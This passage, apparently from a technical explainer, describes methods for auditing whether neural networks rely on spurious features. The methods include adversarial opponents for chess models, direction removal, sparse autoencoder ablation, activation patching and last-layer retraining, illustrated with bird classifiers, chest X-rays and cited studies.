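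An opponent then played White against each model, using only legal moves. After a sequence of moves $s$, the most effective opponent chose

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, W(s)} \;\; \max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after $s$, and $M$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. In words, it looked one move ahead and picked the legal move after which some illegal reply was most probable. Each model played from 1,000 different openings.

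None of the 24 models was sound. Against the models trained on random games, this opponent succeeded at least 97% of the time. For one model trained on 10 million random games, about half of the successes were wrong predictions that the game was over, rather than illegal moves. A model trained in the ordinary way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in only about 39% of games.

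Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was merely staying on familiar ground. Human games contain mostly sensible moves, so the model concentrates on a few of them and steers towards positions like those in its training data. To test this, they began the games with random legal moves:

| Random opening moves | Strongest opponent succeeds | Opponent that plays at random succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 11% |
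| 20 | 67% | 24% |
| 40 | 79% | 36% |
| 60 | 86% | 50% |

Of these sequence models, this one has the fault that most resembles a shortcut. In human games, the usual next move is nearly always legal, so a model can do well by predicting it. Random openings break that correlation, and the error rate rises even against an opponent that isn't trying to cause errors. It is unknown which features of a position the model uses, so it may be relying on a collection of heuristics.

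Another opponent in the experiment chose moves to make the probe's reconstruction of the board as wrong as possible. It was surprisingly weak at provoking illegal moves. When it provoked one from a model trained on one of the three largest datasets, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases. In the rest, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model made it anyway. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the board recovered by the probe has little causal role in most of these models. However, the probe read only the last layer, and the model may use a different encoding of the board in earlier layers.

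### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

A critic can object that behavioural testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Two models may also give the same answers for different reasons, as many of the models in these experiments did on ordinary inputs.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies agents that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Each agent has a learned simulator that predicts how its internal representation will change after an action. Some agents earned high rewards even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers removed the parts of one type of agent, TD-MPC2, that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the simulator alone. On two of the three tasks, performance dropped sharply for agents that had learned from camera images.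 The removed parts had been compensating for a poor simulator, so the agents' scores had not revealed the problem.

Probes don't necessarily help here. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to an otherwise perfect simulator, probes still recovered the machine's state exactly, but the reward fell.

An auditor doesn't have to sample blindly, which answers the first half of the objection. Conflicting examples, detours, random openings and adversarial opponents all focus testing on inputs where the suspected rule and the intended one give different answers. A few hundred such inputs can be more informative than a million ordinary ones, but they can't prove that no failure exists. If a model gets all of 3,000 randomly chosen conflicting cases right, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 0.1%. An adversary may still find the exceptions, and the figure doesn't apply to kinds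 of cases that nobody collected.

The second half of the question is harder to answer but matters less for some purposes. If two models with different mechanisms give the same answer on every input that can occur, including every conflicting one, neither relies on the spurious feature more than the other. The difference in mechanism matters when somebody reuses part of a model or trains it further. An agent with a poor simulator may balance its pole adequately, but somebody who wants to use that simulator to plan a different task needs to test the simulator itself.

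## Changing the model's internals to see what the output depends on

Changing the background of a picture shows whether the model's answer changes, but not whether a direction or cluster found in the activations affects that answer. To test that, an auditor has to alter the activations and run the rest of the network on them. Let $z$ be an input's representation at some layer, and let $s$ be the function the rest of the network uses to compute a score from $z$. For the bird classifier, a convenient score is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "waterbird" to the probability of "landbird". Most internal tests compare $s(z)$ with $s(z')$, where $z'$ is an altered copy of $z$, but readout retraining keeps $z$ the same and replaces $s$.

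### Removing a direction

Suppose the auditor has a candidate direction for the background, scaled to length 1 and called $v$.

1. Estimate $v$ from examples in which the core feature is balanced, ideally the same birds on both backgrounds.
2. Delete the part of each test representation that lies along $v$, which gives $z' = z - \langle z, v\rangle v$.
3. Run the remaining layers on $z'$ and record the score and the answer.
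4. As a control, delete other directions along which the representations vary about as much.
5. Check that the model can still tell the birds apart.

If deleting $v$ changes many answers and the control deletions change few, the model relies on something that lies along $v$. Whether that is the background depends on how $v$ was found in the first step. In the toy model with a shared encoder and 95% aligned data, the background's direction, $(1.8, 2)$, is nearly the same as the bird's. Deleting it reduces the core model's score on an aligned example from 1 to 0.055, even though that model does not use the background. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, the direction is $(0, 2)$, and deleting it leaves the core model's score at 1 and reduces the shortcut model's to 0.

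The weights of a linear probe are a poor substitute for the difference between averages. Suppose one unit holds the background plus some noise, $s + n$, and a second holds only the same noise, $n$. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, but changing the background changes only the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $n + s/2$ in both units, so half of the background stays in the first unit and half moves into the second. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a practical effect of this difference when they trained bird classifiers not to use the background. With a frozen encoder, discouraging use of the averages' direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a probe's direction.

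Deletion can also leave the feature in a form that no single direction captures. For example, pictures with water might fall at $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$ and pictures with land at $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. Both groups have the same average, so comparing averages reveals no direction to delete, but a later layer can separate the groups by comparing the squares of the two coordinates. Fel and colleagues found this kind of encoding after they applied LEACE, a method that equalises the two groups' averages, at a middle layer of the image network DINOv2 during training. The original background direction then detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe with 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Linear detection recovered within two layers. The network had time to adapt because the deletion was in place during training, unlike in an audit of a finished model. Even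 so, an unchanged answer after a deletion in a middle layer is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

The result of a deletion also depends on the value that replaces the old one. If the coordinate along $v$ is about 9 for land and 11 for water, zero is a value that no picture produces, so it does not mean "no background", and the later layers may respond to it in ways they never do in use. Setting the coordinate to the average is safer, and copying it from another real picture is usually safer still, though the combination of the copied value with the rest of the representation may be new to the network.

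### Switching off sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a ready-made list of directions. For each representation, an SAE gives

$$z = b + \sum_k a_k d_k + e$$

where $a_k$ is how active feature $k$ is, $d_k$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. To switch off feature $k$, the auditor subtracts $a_k d_k$ from $z$ and keeps $e$. If the auditor used the SAE's reconstruction instead, the answer might change because of the missing $e$. A fair control switches off equally active features that have nothing to do with the suspected cue. If the answers follow the cue less after the real edit, and the control has little effect, the model was relying on what those features carry.

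Marks and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), with a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. They inspected the features that affected its answers and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which made it much more accurate on balanced data. The method is attractive because they could choose the features without examples of female professors. But a person still had to judge which features were irrelevant, and a feature can do more than its description suggests. It can also do less, like the living-room latent that failed on French text, and then switching it off leaves part of the cue in place.

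Fel and colleagues used a language model to judge which features were irrelevant to detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In the training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and no other patient had one. The researchers took the 120 SAE features that best separated the two classes and had Claude Opus 5.5 score how likely each was to mark something other than the disease. It flagged 38, including ones for drains, electrode leads and text at the image border. Instead of switching these features off, the researchers derived a set of directions from them and trained the readout not to depend on those directions.

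Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions that used the directions from the flagged features matched or exceeded 56.0%. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 points. The improvement over ordinary training is believable, but the results are weak evidence that any version did better than training on balanced data.

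### Swapping activations between paired inputs

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, avoids the need to invent a value. For a counterfactual pair of gull pictures, one with a forest and one with the ocean, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the ocean picture, the source, and save its representation $h_s$ at a chosen place.
2. Run the model on the forest picture, the base, but replace its representation $h_b$ at that place with $h_s$.
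3. Record how far the score moves from its value for the unaltered forest picture.
4. Repeat with a source that shows a different forest, as a control.

The pair differs only in background, so any change in the score beyond the control's is an effect of the background that passes through the swapped part of the network. Swapping the final representation must reproduce the source's score exactly, because the readout receives nothing else. In that case the internal and behavioural tests are the same measurement, and a discrepancy would mean a bug. Swaps at different points earlier in the network can show which parts carry the effect.

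To test a direction $v$, an auditor swaps only the part of the representation along it, giving $z' = h_b + \langle h_s - h_b, v\rangle v$. This swap can produce effects that the model never shows in normal use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with two units. In a version adapted to birds, the first unit changes by 1 when the background changes, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the score, but the background never changes it. Swapping both units therefore leaves the score unchanged. Swapping only along the diagonal between them changes each unit by 0.5, which changes the score by 0.5. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the background affects the output through the diagonal.

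Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this illusion as activating a "dormant parallel pathway". The edit makes the model behave as if the feature had changed, but through a route that the feature does not use. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, but ask for further evidence that the model uses the chosen part. Other researchers have disputed their reading of one such case.

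Swapping the whole representation at the same place would provide further evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose this full swap as the reference for every partial swap, because it transfers everything the network computed there and involves no training. They prove that if one splits a representation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the score in the opposite direction.

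Methods that learn a direction often do exceed it. Distributed alignment search, a popular one, trains the direction so that the swap produces the source's answer, and the usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. For film reviews in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along the learned direction in the final representation moved the score three times as far as swapping the whole representation. When all pairs share one readout direction, the largest possible ratio is about

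$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the average change in the representation and the direction to which the output responds. The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.1 at 79. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the true effect and no longer for the largest one. Across fourteen models, the learned effects in the final representation came down close to the effect of the whole swap.

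It is therefore a warning sign when swapping part of a representation has a larger effect than swapping all of it. A smaller effect doesn't rule out the problem, because some of it may still come through a dormant route. Swapping the whole representation can also mislead at places that do not carry all the information about the input. In Pythia-410m, swapping the representations at just two word positions moved the score about 20% further than replacing the entire input did, presumably because the rest of the network was still processing the original sentence, which created a mixture that no real sentence produces.

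### Retraining only the readout

Removal and swapping ask whether the model uses the background. Readout retraining, also known as last-layer retraining, asks whether it could have used the bird. The standard recipe comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*:

1. Collect held-out examples with equal numbers from each combination of label and spurious feature.
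2. Fit the new readout to their frozen representations by logistic regression.
3. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.
4. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after on test data that played no part in the fit.

The control is a readout refitted on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. If the readout refitted on balanced data does much better, the final representation encodes the core feature, and the original readout gave the spurious feature too much weight. In the toy model, retraining turns the shortcut readout into the core readout when the encoder outputs $(c, s)$, but cannot raise accuracy above 50% on balanced data when the encoder outputs only $s$.

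Before this work, several experiments had suggested that networks with a strong shortcut might not learn the core feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues trained bird classifiers on data with different degrees of correlation and tested each on ordinary pictures and on pictures in which a grey background replaced the scenery:

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
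|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The last network had never seen a conflicting example. It did badly when the background disagreed with the bird, yet with the background gone it recognised the birds almost as well as the network from balanced data. (An auditor who tested it only on grey backgrounds would have missed the shortcut completely.)

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so they may have learned some features of birds before training on data with the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and a harder-to-classify object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout could still recover the core feature well if the bottom half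 showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of images, a new readout worked for all three kinds of image.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the readout was retrained, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across the paper's image and text datasets, no specialised training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training. The methods had mostly improved how the readout weighted the features, and had hardly improved the features themselves.

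Retraining sometimes seemed to help even without balanced groups, and it was unclear why. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested whether the new readout benefits from a wide margin on the held-out examples and found evidence against it. Correlations between the smallest margin in a group and accuracy on that group were below 0.3 on Waterbirds and around zero on a dataset of online comments. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the readout had not reached the maximum-margin solution.

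Group balance explained the results much better. At a given balance, a retrained readout did about as well as a whole network trained at that balance, with correlations above 0.9 on two of the four datasets. Methods that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the original model gave to the correct label. For example, if $\gamma = 4$ and $\hat p$ is 0.99 on aligned examples and 0.1 on conflicting ones, the conflicting examples carry 65% of the weight even when they make up only 5% of the data.

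An auditor can therefore infer little about what the encoder has learned when retraining on unbalanced data fails. A failure on balanced data is more informative, but only about the final representation. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

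### Which layers are responsible

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, the October 2025 study that attributed the encoding of shortcuts mainly to early layers and the loss of core features mainly to late ones, also measured how much each part contributes. It divided networks into six blocks, the last of which is the readout, and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from data with a spurious correlation. To measure the loss of the core feature, it gave the first $i$ blocks the skewed data and let the others adapt to them on clean data. If $\mathrm{er}_i$ is the error of that hybrid on clean test pictures, block $i$ is responsible for the share

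$$\frac{\mathrm{er}_i - \mathrm{er}_{i-1}}{\mathrm{er}_6 - \mathrm{er}_0}$$

A ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error of 2.1% when all its blocks learned from clean data and 18.2% when they all learned from skewed data. The readout accounted for 67% of the increase and the block before it for another 29%. So if only the readout had learned from clean data, the error would have been about 7.4%. Across all the architectures and datasets with the stronger correlation and the same optimiser, the readout's share ranged from 67% to 88%. This fits the success of readout retraining. It also means that "forgetting", the study's name for this loss, is partly a misnomer, because a readout that gives the bird too little weight has not erased information about the bird from the representation beneath.

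The layers that encode a shortcut vary, and they are not always early ones. A vision transformer encoded a watermark in the corner of a picture mostly in its second and third blocks. In CelebA, where gender predicted hair colour, 59% to 65% of the encoding came from the block just before the readout, whatever the architecture. No single block explained the shortcut in any of the main tests. An auditor who edits one layer and sees little change therefore cannot rule out reliance on the shortcut, and the right layer to edit may differ between models.

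*Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) followed individual visual patterns through a model that had learned a shortcut. The patterns remained traceable through most layers and weakened only at the end, where the network pools spatial detail. Deliberately weakening them changed what the predictions relied on. The same patterns were separable in a model trained without the shortcut, so finding them in a layer would not distinguish the two models.

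### Changing how strongly a model encodes a feature

Researchers can also train several models that encode a feature to different degrees, rather than edit a finished model, and check whether behaviour changes with the strength of the encoding. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age in chest X-rays. Age is a difficult case because it affects the risk of disease, so some use of it may be legitimate. They count the use of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without improving its accuracy much.

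1. Add a second output that predicts age from the same representation as the diagnosis.
2. Scale its training signal, using positive values to make the representation encode age more strongly and negative ones to make it encode age less. They used 25 values with five training runs each.
3. Freeze each of the 125 models, fit a linear predictor of age to its representation and record the average error.
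4. Measure how much the rates of correct and false alarms vary with the patient's age.
5. Correlate the error in predicting age with this unfairness, leaving out models that diagnose poorly. A negative correlation means that models that encode age more strongly are less fair.

The researchers tested the method by changing the training data for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. With the original data, the correlation was −0.22. It was −0.67 when they removed patients until those with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without. With matched ages it was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The method thus responded to a known change in the shortcut's strength.

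They also compared models that encoded age equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age for models trained on the matched data, and by 47% for those trained on the biased data. Measuring only how well the representations encoded age would not have revealed this difference.

A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But the correlation between encoding and unfairness was −0.18 and not significant, so Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably has another main cause. The correlation for effusion in the original X-ray data, which they count as a shortcut, is hardly larger, at −0.22. They also note that the method detects shortcut learning in a training setup and does not measure its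 strength. Someone who receives a finished model and cannot retrain it cannot use the method.

Fel and colleagues change reliance more directly. They add a penalty to the training loss for every response of the score to the unwanted feature, in the simplest version

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\nabla s(z)$ is the gradient, which tells how the score responds to small changes in $z$. They call this reliance shaping. In their version of Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training pictures, so the labels gave the network no reason to prefer the bird. The extra information came from pictures of 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, which supplied $v$.

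When all of DINOv2's weights were trained with the penalty at the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. Under three of the forms, including the one above, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly, so these networks encode the background about as clearly as before but rely on it far less. The most accurate forms instead removed information about the background from the last layer so thoroughly that even a new nonlinear probe could not detect it.

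The experiments also showed that a direction test can mislead. When the researchers kept $v$ fixed, the network encoded the background along a new direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing $v$ every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. If a developer trains a model against one background direction and then reports that deleting it changes nothing, that is very little evidence that the model ignores the background. The auditor should estimate a new direction from the finished model.

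*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes a method intended to work without specifying the shortcut feature. During training, the method adds noise to each coordinate of a representation in proportion to that coordinate's correlation with the label, on the assumption that shortcut coordinates correlate with the label more strongly than core ones. The paper reports strong results on standard benchmarks. But the assumption fails in the toy model, where the correlation is 1 for the bird and 0.9 for the background, so the bird would receive more noise.

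### When internal and behavioural tests agree

Agreement should mean more than that both tests found "an effect". Suppose that replacing land with water in 500 pairs of pictures raises the log odds of "waterbird" by 2.0 on average. The auditor then swaps only the part along the background direction between the same pairs, at the final layer. The size of the result matters as well as its sign:

| Average change from the partial swap | Likely explanation |
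|---|---|
| 1.8 | The direction carries most of the background's effect |
| 0.2 | The model relies on the background, but mostly through something else |
| 4.0 | The edit adds an effect that the background does not have in use |

A result of 1.8 is convincing if it passes three further checks. First, the swap should have its largest effects on the same pairs where editing the picture did, since two averages can match by accident. Second, swaps between two pictures of forests should have almost no effect. Third, giving a gull in a forest the background coordinate of an ocean picture should correct the classifier's mistakes on such gulls, without changing how it responds to a change of bird.

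When the tests disagree about whether the model relies on the feature, the auditor should normally trust the behavioural one, provided the edited pictures are sound, because reliance is defined by what happens to the output when the feature changes. If editing the pictures changed 180 answers, a partial swap that has no effect shows only that the auditor picked the wrong direction or layer, or that the feature affects the output through several routes.

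The swap may also change the score when editing the picture doesn't. This may happen because the swap activates a dormant route or creates activations that the model never produces. The model may also have real routes from the background whose effects cancel. If one raises the score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the model as a whole does not rely on the background for those pictures, but retraining the readout or reusing the encoder may stop the effects from cancelling. The auditor can check for this by swapping the whole representation at each of several earlier places and looking for effects of opposite sign.
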